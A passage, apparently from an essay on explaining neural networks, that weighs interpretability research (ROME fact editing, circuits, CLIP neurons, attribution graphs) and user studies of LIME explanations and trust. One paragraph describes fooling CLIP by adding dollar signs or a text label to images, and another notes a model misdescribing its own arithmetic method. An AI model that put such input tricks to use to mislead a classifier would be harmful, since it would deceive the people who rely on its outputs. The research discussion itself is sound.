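Machine B, the spam filter that computes its answers, contains a rule because somebody wrote one. A neural network learns in training instead, and what it learns may not follow any rule that a person could state. If so, requiring tacitly known rules would disqualify every explanation of a network, including those from the methods that Lam prefers. Researchers have been looking inside networks for years and now have a good deal of evidence about whether they contain such rules.

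### Davies's doubt

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his test for tacit knowledge, because a network's internal pattern for "coffee" varies with the words around it. In a program that works with symbols, "coffee" is the same symbol wherever it appears, so one mechanism can respond to it every time. Davies argued in 1989 that no single cause serves every case in a network, and that it is at best approximately true that such a network tacitly knows a rule.

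An invented network with three units suggests that a varying pattern need not be fatal.

| Phrase | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drinking coffee" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| "a cup of coffee" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| "drinking water" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

No unit has the same activity for both coffee phrases, so anyone who checked the units one at a time would find nothing in common. But a later unit that adds the first two activities and subtracts the third gets 1.1 for both phrases, and could trigger the same processing.

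Sums like this are easy to find after the fact, so one is a serious candidate for a common cause only if it also works for phrases that weren't used to find it and affects the rest of the network.

### Budding's relaxed condition

Budding keeps two of Davies's three conditions, that inputs and outputs mean something and that related outputs have a common cause. She relaxes the third to require that related inputs have similar patterns instead of an identical property. She argues that language models meet this relaxed condition because their embedding layer gives words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers.

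Similarity makes a common cause possible but does not show that there is one. The patterns for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are presumably similar too, since both are sights in Paris, but a model that treated them as the same thing would make many mistakes. Budding cites an experiment that changed what a language model said about particular facts as evidence of common causes.

### Editing a fact

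In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied how language models complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle. These models process text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately.

Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to find out where the answer comes from. They first ran the model normally and recorded its internal activity. They then added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the answer wrong. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the recorded activity at one place, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the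 noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity in layer 15 at the last part of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward parts mattered much more than attention.

This suggested that the feed-forward part works like a memory, which takes in a pattern for the subject (the key) and returns a pattern for what the model has learned about it (the value). Meng and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting single memories, for example to put the Space Needle in Paris. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), works out the key k for the subject and a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes one layer's weights so that k leads to the new value, while disturbing other memories as little as possible. It follows from their formula that a text with some other key q gets this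 share of the change:

(q · C⁻¹k) / (k · C⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the keys that the model produces for a sample of Wikipedia text. The share is 1 when q equals k. Another sentence about the Space Needle should have nearly the same key and so get nearly the whole change, while a sentence about an unrelated subject should get almost none. In this setting, Budding's idea that similar patterns can share a cause can be stated exactly.

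The table gives the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 2,000 invented facts. Meng and colleagues counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, both in the edited sentence and in rephrased versions. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, they counted how often the true answer remained more probable than the new one.

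| Method | New answer ahead, edited sentence | New answer ahead, rephrased | True answer ahead, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Retraining one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Retraining with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After limited retraining, the model still gave the old answer for about half of the rephrased sentences. Unlimited retraining spread the new answer to most of the similar subjects as well. ROME came close to what Davies's test predicts for a common cause. Budding counts the imperfect scores as a reason for caution, but ROME's 78.9% is better than it looks, because the unedited model scored only 83.0%.

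The edits also affected longer texts. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text in which he collaborated with "a fellow physician". The field it gave for Robert Millikan, another physicist, did not change.

However, the edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which takes a separate edit to change. A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would stop naming it as Seattle's landmark. If the model has any tacit knowledge here, it is of a narrower rule that leads from the Space Needle to Seattle but not from Seattle to the Space Needle.

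### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because causal tracing, on average, locates facts in the early layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many seemed to be stored in other layers, such as 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 usually worked anyway. The correlation between the strength of the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of edits there was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

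Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less, 58.5% on average, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing's small contribution therefore doesn't seem to be due only to ROME's high scores, which averaged above 96% at every layer they tested except the last and may have left little for tracing to explain.

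They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer can then override what the others contribute. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a piece of information, and that where to intervene to change its output is a separate question.

Budding takes this as a warning that tracing may not find the common cause reliably. It also raises a problem for her use of the edits. Machine A is the spam filter that looks up its four answers in a table. If we put a new instruction in front of the table that gives any message with the first word a score of 1, both first-word answers change together and the other two stay the same. This is the pattern we would see if the first two answers already had a common cause, but they had none until the new instruction created one.

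ROME may do something similar. Its success with rephrased sentences shows that the model has similar keys for the Space Needle in different sentences, which supports Budding's relaxed condition on inputs. That success does not show that one mechanism produced all the old answers. Evans's test of forgetting would be more direct, because researchers would switch off the suspected mechanism without writing anything new into the model, then check whether it stopped answering "Seattle" however the prompt was worded.

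Hase and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Lam's position than with Davies's, because Lam wants researchers to localise a rule, while Davies asks only for a common cause.

### From pictures of neurons to circuits

The research that Lam favours moved from feature visualisation, which shows only what activates a unit, to the connections between units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks consist of features, which weights join into circuits. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of units, like the sum in the coffee example. One circuit combines features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a feature for a dog's head.

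Olah and colleagues' best example is a family of units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit seems to detect curves at a particular angle. Images generated to excite a unit contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. Artificial curves excite it only if they are near its particular angle. When Olah and colleagues rotated a photograph, the unit gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started.

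They also looked at the circuit around each unit. The strongest weights leading into a unit form the shape of the curve it detects, and later units use its output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to their theory, and the result behaved much like the original.

This goes well beyond feature visualisation, and the handwritten version is especially good evidence because a mistaken theory would be unlikely to reproduce the units' behaviour. Olah and colleagues cannot rule out that something else occasionally excites the units, and they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Curves are also an easy case, because somebody who has been refused a loan wants to know about a much more abstract rule.

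Many units have more than one meaning, and Olah and colleagues call these polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which makes the circuit very hard to read.

### Why CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod

OpenAI researchers studying CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found a neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another, which they call the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". This suggested a way to fool the model. When the researchers added dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

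The labelled apple that Kästner and Crook discuss comes from the same research. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that the label read "iPod", and that the word "pizza" likewise led the model to classify a dog as a pizza.

The finance neuron looks like a common cause of CLIP's responses to piggy banks and dollar signs, and the successful trick with the poodle supports this. But the researchers changed the picture, not the neuron, and dollar signs may well activate other units too. A better test in Davies's sense would be to switch off the neuron and show CLIP the same poodle picture again.

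OpenAI's researchers could interpret most of the units they examined in CLIP. They never found one for San Francisco, although CLIP often recognises photographs of the city. They believe the network represents this information in a less obvious form, perhaps as a direction in activation space. Someone who looked only at single units would wrongly conclude that CLIP had no information about San Francisco.

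### Tracing the steps of a language model

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, researchers moved from features to circuits because a list of features describes what a network represents but not how it combines those features to produce an answer. The review therefore treats a circuit as a graph of parts that act on one another.

Researchers at Anthropic now draw such graphs for language models. Because these models also have polysemantic units, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in for a model's feed-forward parts. The stand-in has a great many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and the features are easier to interpret than the original units. For a given prompt, they plot an attribution graph, which shows which features are active and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. They developed the method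 on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic reports an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas were active in the intermediate steps before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had only memorised "Austin" as the answer to this question, the replacement should not have produced the capital of California.

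The two-path addition of 36 and 59 also comes from this research. The two-path method and the schoolbook method that the model described both give 95, so they are equivalent in the way Quine's two grammars are, but here evidence from inside the network favoured the two-path method.

The model may tacitly know a rule even though it misdescribed its method, since most speakers cannot state the rules of their grammar. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. The two-path addition was presumably part of the automatic processing.

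Attribution graphs share a weakness with LIME. Their features belong to a surrogate for part of the model, and the surrogate can match the outputs of the parts it replaces while computing them differently. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish their work, describes how such surrogates can go wrong. The researchers' main safeguard is to make changes in the original model too, as they did with Texas and California, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

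The original graphs also did not explain how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to, though a later version of the method covers this. Each graph is a local explanation, so to show that the Texas features are a common cause, researchers would have to find that the same features influence the model's answers to many questions about Texas.

### Networks with random weights

Anyone who looks through thousands of features will find some that seem meaningful. One check is to replace a network's weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. A random network has learned nothing, so a method that finds just as many such features in it cannot be detecting learned rules.

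Some popular measures fail this test. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features much as Anthropic's stand-in does. To score the features automatically, they typically have a language model describe what each one responds to, and then check how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its result in its title. (Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.)

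The result is plausible because a random network still receives real sentences, so it may well have a feature that is active whenever the word "coffee" appears. The description of that feature would be correct, but it would be about the text rather than anything the network had learned to do.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured the connections instead. A Jacobian is a table of how much each feature after a calculation changes when a feature before it changes. These tables were always much sparser in trained networks than in random ones, so each feature depended on relatively few others. The new method's features got about the same automated scores as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, so its advantage would not have shown up in those scores.

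Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports early results suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. This is encouraging for the tacit-knowledge standard, because a common cause depends on how parts of the model are connected.

### Quine's challenge inside the network

Evans and Davies's answer to Quine assumes that only one of the rules that fit a system's behaviour also matches what goes on inside it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this assumption in networks small enough for every possible explanation to be checked. The networks had learned simple logical functions, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

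Several circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour on their own, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not give a unique explanation either. More than one algorithm matched the network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network's activity.

Having several circuits is not necessarily a problem. A network may contain spare copies of a rule, just as a person may have two kidneys. Several interpretations of one circuit are more troubling, and the spam filter shows how they can arise. Suppose machine B has a word unit, which is on when the first word is present, and a pair unit, which is on when both words are. Its score is

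f = 0.2 + 0.1 × word unit + 0.6 × pair unit

The first word could add 0.1 whenever it appears, with the pair adding a further 0.6. Or the first word could add 0.1 only when it appears without the second, with the pair adding 0.7. Both rules fit all four messages, so a researcher next intervenes by taking the message with both words, which scores 0.9, and removing the pair's contribution.

| Rule | What the researcher switches off | Predicted score | Actual score |
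|---|---|---|---|
| First word adds 0.1, pair adds a further 0.6 | The pair unit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First word on its own adds 0.1, pair adds 0.7 | Both units | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The rules differ on which internal state stands for the pair, so testing them requires different interventions, and both predictions are correct. Because the score is a weighted sum of the two units, the predictions for every other intervention of this kind would also be correct. Quine's puzzle therefore arises again even though the researcher can see everything inside the machine.

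Whether the rule with 0.7 is in machine B depends on what counts as a part of the machine. If the stored numbers are its real parts, the rule is not there, because machine B stores 0.1 and 0.6, not 0.7. Raising the 0.1 changes the scores of both messages with the first word, whereas the rule with 0.7 would need two changes to do the same. But if features are directions, as Olah and colleagues propose, then "word unit minus pair unit" is as good a part as either unit, and it represents the first word on its own.

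There is still some reason to prefer the 0.6 rule. Under the 0.7 rule, a researcher who wanted to add "first word on its own" to a message with both words would have to set the word unit to 2. No message ever sets the unit to 2, so part of the evidence for the 0.7 rule would come from a state that never occurs when the machine runs normally.

Conversely, a model can use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task. The circuits shared few connections, and a circuit for one version often reproduced the model's behaviour on another poorly. The usual search methods can hide these differences. When the examples came from two tasks with different mechanisms, the search returned one circuit that combined both and did about as well as separate circuits. A researcher could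 easily mistake this combined circuit for a single mechanism shared by both tasks.

Its remedy is to group examples that the model seems to process in the same way and look for a circuit in each group. The groups are only hypotheses about how the mechanisms differ. If they are correct, the model has a common cause for some cases of a task but not for all of them, which places it somewhere between a speaker with one axiom per word and a speaker with a phrasebook.

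### What defenders answer

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatist could require only that an explanation predict what the network will do and help people change it. Either rule for machine B would satisfy a moderator who wanted to know how the filter scores messages or how to correct it.

This attitude is sensible, but it means giving up the tacit-knowledge view's claim that internal explanations state the one rule the system follows. If we choose between rules by their usefulness, internal explanations are better than LIME's because they support more predictions, including predictions about interventions. This position is close to the view that explanations are idealised models.

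Internal evidence can still exclude many rules, even when it doesn't leave exactly one. Evans wanted to know whether a speaker has 20 axioms or 100, and experiments can often answer such questions. Both rules for machine B treat it as computing its scores, and the interventions distinguish it from machine A, which looks them up. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 is likewise evidence that the model doesn't carry the one, even if the two paths can be described in several other ways.

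Requiring more kinds of evidence would rule out more candidate explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a framework that requires explanations to meet several complementary criteria. Rabiza, who defends mechanistic explanation of AI, includes a step called recomposition, in which researchers take the system apart and then put the parts back together. The handwritten curve detectors are a good example of recomposition.

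It is also unclear how far results from tiny networks apply to large ones. A logical function of two inputs has only four cases, so researchers have very little to test a rule against. With a language model, they can express the same fact in thousands of different sentences, which gives a wrong rule many more chances to fail. But a language model also has far more units, and so more ways to combine them into something that matches a favoured rule.

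### What would settle whether a network knows a rule

*Zoom In* suggests studying neural networks as biologists study organisms, and making claims about them that evidence could refute. One such claim would be that a single mechanism in GPT-J produces the answer "Seattle" in all sentences about where the Space Needle is. Researchers should specify in advance which sentences the claim covers and which it excludes, such as those about the Space Needle's height or other buildings in Seattle. They could then find the mechanism using ten wordings, switch it off, and test whether GPT-J still produces "Seattle" for a hundred new ones.

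If the answers have a common cause, the model should stop answering "Seattle" in nearly all of the new wordings and otherwise behave almost as before. If it memorised each wording separately, it should lose the answer mostly in the original ten. Switching off an equally large part of the network elsewhere should have much less effect. If it doesn't, the researchers may simply have damaged the model. They should also run their search on a copy with random weights to check that it doesn't find equally convincing mechanisms there.

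Researchers should also test rival rules by carrying out an intervention for which the rules predict different results. If the rules predict the same result for every intervention anyone can think of, researchers should report both.

The result will rarely be all or nothing. If the model loses "Seattle" in 95 of the 100 new wordings, Davies might rightly say that it is only approximately true that the model knows the rule. But a bank that could say the same of its loan model, and list the exceptions, would explain how the model works far better than any LIME chart can.

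LIME could still help the bank decide what to look for. If credit history has a large coefficient for many applicants, it makes sense to search for a mechanism that deals with credit history, although the coefficient cannot show whether there is one.

Failing to find a mechanism would be weak evidence that the network lacks one, since a backup copy may have taken over or the mechanism may be a direction in the network's activations that nobody tested. Evidence that the network had memorised its answers would be more convincing. If researchers could remove its answer to one wording of a question without affecting its answers to other wordings, that would suggest it had stored each answer separately, like Evans's speaker with the phrasebook.

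## What experiments show about explanations and people's trust

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide when to trust a model, so researchers have also tested explanations on students, crowd workers, data scientists and doctors. Early results were encouraging, but most later results were not.

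### The LIME paper's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues first asked people to choose between two classifiers that separate writing about atheism from writing about Christianity. One was the classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting", and they had trained the other after removing many such words. The first classified 94.0% of newsgroup posts correctly, against 88.6% for the second. Anyone who chose by those scores would have picked the classifier that did worse on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, where the first was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%.

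The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each compared the classifiers' explanations of six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The four groups of 100 people differed in the explanation method (LIME or the greedy method) and in how an algorithm had picked the posts. All four groups were good at finding the better classifier, and people did best with LIME and a varied set of posts.

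In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore, and Ribeiro and colleagues used each person's choices to retrain it, producing ten new classifiers. Five new people then repeated the task on each of the ten, and another five on each of the resulting 50. A chain of three people took about 11 minutes and removed 200 words on average when the algorithm picked a varied set of posts. The final classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

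Neither experiment included a group without explanations. This matters mainly for the second, because workers given a plain list of common words might have deleted many of the same ones. In the first, people who had seen only the posts would have had little basis for their answers anyway.

In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two wrong ones, for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

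| Students who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME's explanations were right about this classifier, and nearly all the students understood them. But the students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and being asked the same questions twice may have made them more suspicious. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so the results would have looked the same if seeing any explanation made students trust a classifier less.

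### Reported trust, reliance and correct reliance

The students said whether they trusted the classifier, which is reported trust. Reliance is how people act on a model's advice, such as how often they follow it. People rely on a model correctly when they can tell whether its advice is right and follow or reject it accordingly.

In an invented example, a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them.

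| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (80 cases) | 70 | 76 |
| Follows wrong advice (20 cases) | 10 | 16 |
| Total reliance | 80 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, the officer relies on the model more and might well report trusting it more, but makes just as many mistakes. The officer catches only a fifth of the model's errors, down from half without explanations.

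Trust is warranted only if it depends on how trustworthy the model is. Reported trust and total reliance can rise whether the model is good or bad, so an increase in either doesn't show that people have better reasons to trust it. An increase in correct reliance can show this, because relying on a model correctly requires people to treat good and bad advice differently.

Accuracy alone is not enough either, because an officer who always followed the model would also be right 80 times without judging anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of correct reliance. In 20 of them, people decided first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This lets researchers count how often people who were wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who were right reject wrong advice. Cases where the person and the model agreed from the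 start can't be used for either count.

Even correct reliance would not show that an explanation is faithful, since Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would produce it too.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this on two models with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

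In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. Half of the model's outputs in this version were wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the true answer. In another version, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output for an altered copy of the input.

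LIME raised the students' accuracy on the census data by 11.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.83. On film reviews the gain was 0.99 points, with a margin of 9.58, so the experiment could not rule out either a useful gain or a loss. The census result is the best direct evidence that LIME helps people understand a model, but it was the only significant result in ten tests, each of one explanation method on one type of data. If no method worked, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time.

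A reader can understand a LIME explanation correctly and still mispredict the model, as one film review shows. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME's formula started from a baseline of 0.91 and gave each of five words a weight of less than 0.04. An altered version of the review replaced three of those words, calling the film "teary" and its events "devoid". The weights suggested that this would make little difference, but the model rated the altered version as negative. LIME measures the effect of removing words, which may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing them.

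Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed why the model had given its answer. LIME was among the highest-rated methods for both types of data. But they found no evidence that students predicted the model's answers better when they had rated its explanation highly, so people's ratings are a doubtful way to judge whether an explanation is good.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

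People who build models might read explanations more critically than others do. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in census data and a model trained on it. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature, so its charts show the model itself. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model.

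The researchers had planted several faults. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if somebody had filled in missing ages with the average. This made the predicted income jump at 38, but only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, while rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

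Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to put the model into use. Few people in any group expressed suspicion of the data, the model or the tools.

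These studies did not use LIME, and the second measured what people said they would do. Still, they show that a faithful explanation is not enough to keep people from trusting a model too much. The additive model's charts were accurate, and the person who found the jump at 38 convincing was looking at one of them.

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later compared such tools with no tool at all, giving 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with static charts spent a fifth as long as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute this to people stopping once they have an answer that seems good enough, which a chart supplies quickly. Experience may help somewhat. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed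 and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious.

### Teams of people and AI

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that if the AI is more accurate alone than people are with its help, such a result cannot show that explanations help people judge advice. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from an AI. But the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better still by always following its advice.

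Bansal and colleagues, who included Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words selected using LIME. Workers earned more for correct answers, and those who judged reviews could not earn an extra bonus by copying the AI.

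On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, adding explanations also did not significantly improve on showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

For the beer reviews and the logic questions, the averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as with the imaginary loan officer. For the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes there obvious and learned to be wary of it.

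They also tested explanations written by a person. For the reviews, one researcher picked out the most convincing phrase for each verdict, regardless of what the AI had relied on. These highlights could match the AI's reasons only by chance, but people who saw them were about as accurate as people who saw LIME's in the same format. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the handmade highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, though the highlights did not make people more accurate.

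*Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019) reported a similar preference in a small pilot study. The researchers cut photographs of everyday objects down to the parts that supported a label, using parts chosen by LIME for one set and by volunteers for the other. Fifteen people then rated how much they would trust an image classifier that gave each cut-out as its explanation. The average rating was 3.83 for the volunteers' cut-outs and 2.99 for LIME's. The volunteers' cut-outs could not have been faithful to the classifier, because the volunteers were explaining their own judgments.

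### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw images meant to show which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

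| What clinicians saw | Change from their own accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the explanations reduced the harm to clinicians' accuracy by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations could have helped modestly or made accuracy slightly worse. Even a 7.2-point improvement would not have brought clinicians back to their accuracy without AI.

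The explanations gave the clinicians reason to doubt the model, because they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This is much like the snow behind the wolves, which 25 of 27 students noticed. The different tasks may explain the different results. Ribeiro and colleagues asked students how the classifier worked and whether they trusted it, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. The students also knew a lot about how models go wrong.

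### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent research finds that explanations raise reported trust slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. If the relationship is linear, explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to any particular system. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys, so the result is weak evidence of whether people trusted the right models.

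*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found one of the clearest recent increases in reported trust. Explanations in the form of rules, pictures and written text all raised people's scores on a trust questionnaire. With rules, for example, the average rose from 56.4 to 59.9.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, suggests that people who trust an AI more may check its claims less. Participants who reported more trust used the AI's explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less often (−0.29). One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations cannot show whether the trust or the behavior came first. Sun, whose thesis appears to use the same data, treats the trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance", an example of how loosely researchers still use these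 terms.

In studies that measured decisions, the pattern from 2020 has mostly held. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, although their confidence had risen. They knew the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, but a larger body of medical research has produced similar findings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of what had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review, or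 15.7%, were judged to have a low risk of bias.

Another of those eight compared LIME with counterfactual images and layer-wise relevance propagation. The 118 participants reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction with the counterfactual images, but they were not medical experts and were giving their own opinions.

Raees and Papangelis found mixed effects on correct reliance across their 22 studies. They list feature-based explanations, which include LIME, as having no effect. Requiring people to think harder about the advice helped, as did giving them a second opinion. Twenty studies used people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not carry over to professionals using real systems.

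Explanations from language models are a partial exception. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which measured people's accuracy and false trust separately, found that people who could not solve a problem themselves did much better with an explanation than with the AI's solution alone. This may be because a written argument gives people steps to check, which a LIME chart does not. If so, the argument can help even if the model reached its answer in some other way, since people are judging the answer rather than the model. However, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without examining them closely, and proposes offering supportive explanations only when a person's trust is low.

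### Valid explanations that mislead and false ones that persuade

On the statistical view, none of this makes LIME's coefficients invalid, just as an average remains correct if a newspaper misinterprets it. But Bordt and colleagues expected explanations to be useful mainly to people with statistical training. Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the charts showed, which suggests that such training is not enough.

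The results also suggest that finding a model's own rules isn't enough to make trust justified. An additive model's curves are its rules, and people still accepted a strange jump in one of them. They read those charts more accurately than SHAP's, so a faithful explanation may be easier to use well, but the reader must also know enough about the subject to recognise a bad rule.

These experiments matter most to the view that explanations are idealised models, because on that view a good explanation is one that gives people understanding. By that standard, LIME did well on Hase and Bansal's census data, but there is little evidence that it helps with film reviews. The same chart may also be a good explanation for a graduate student looking for faults and a poor one for a clinician with a patient waiting.

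A reliabilist can treat the model, the explanation and the reader as a single process and measure how often it gives the right answer. Bansal and colleagues did much the same and found that a confidence score worked as well as an explanation. For the biased X-ray models, checking accuracy separately for patients over 80 would probably have been a better safeguard than hoping that clinicians would notice the bones. But somebody has to think of checking by age, and an explanation could give an auditor that idea.

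Much of this evidence concerns explanations that nobody had shown to be faithful to the model. If readers gain little from them, the cause may be the explanations, the readers or both.

### Varying the truth of an explanation but not its appearance

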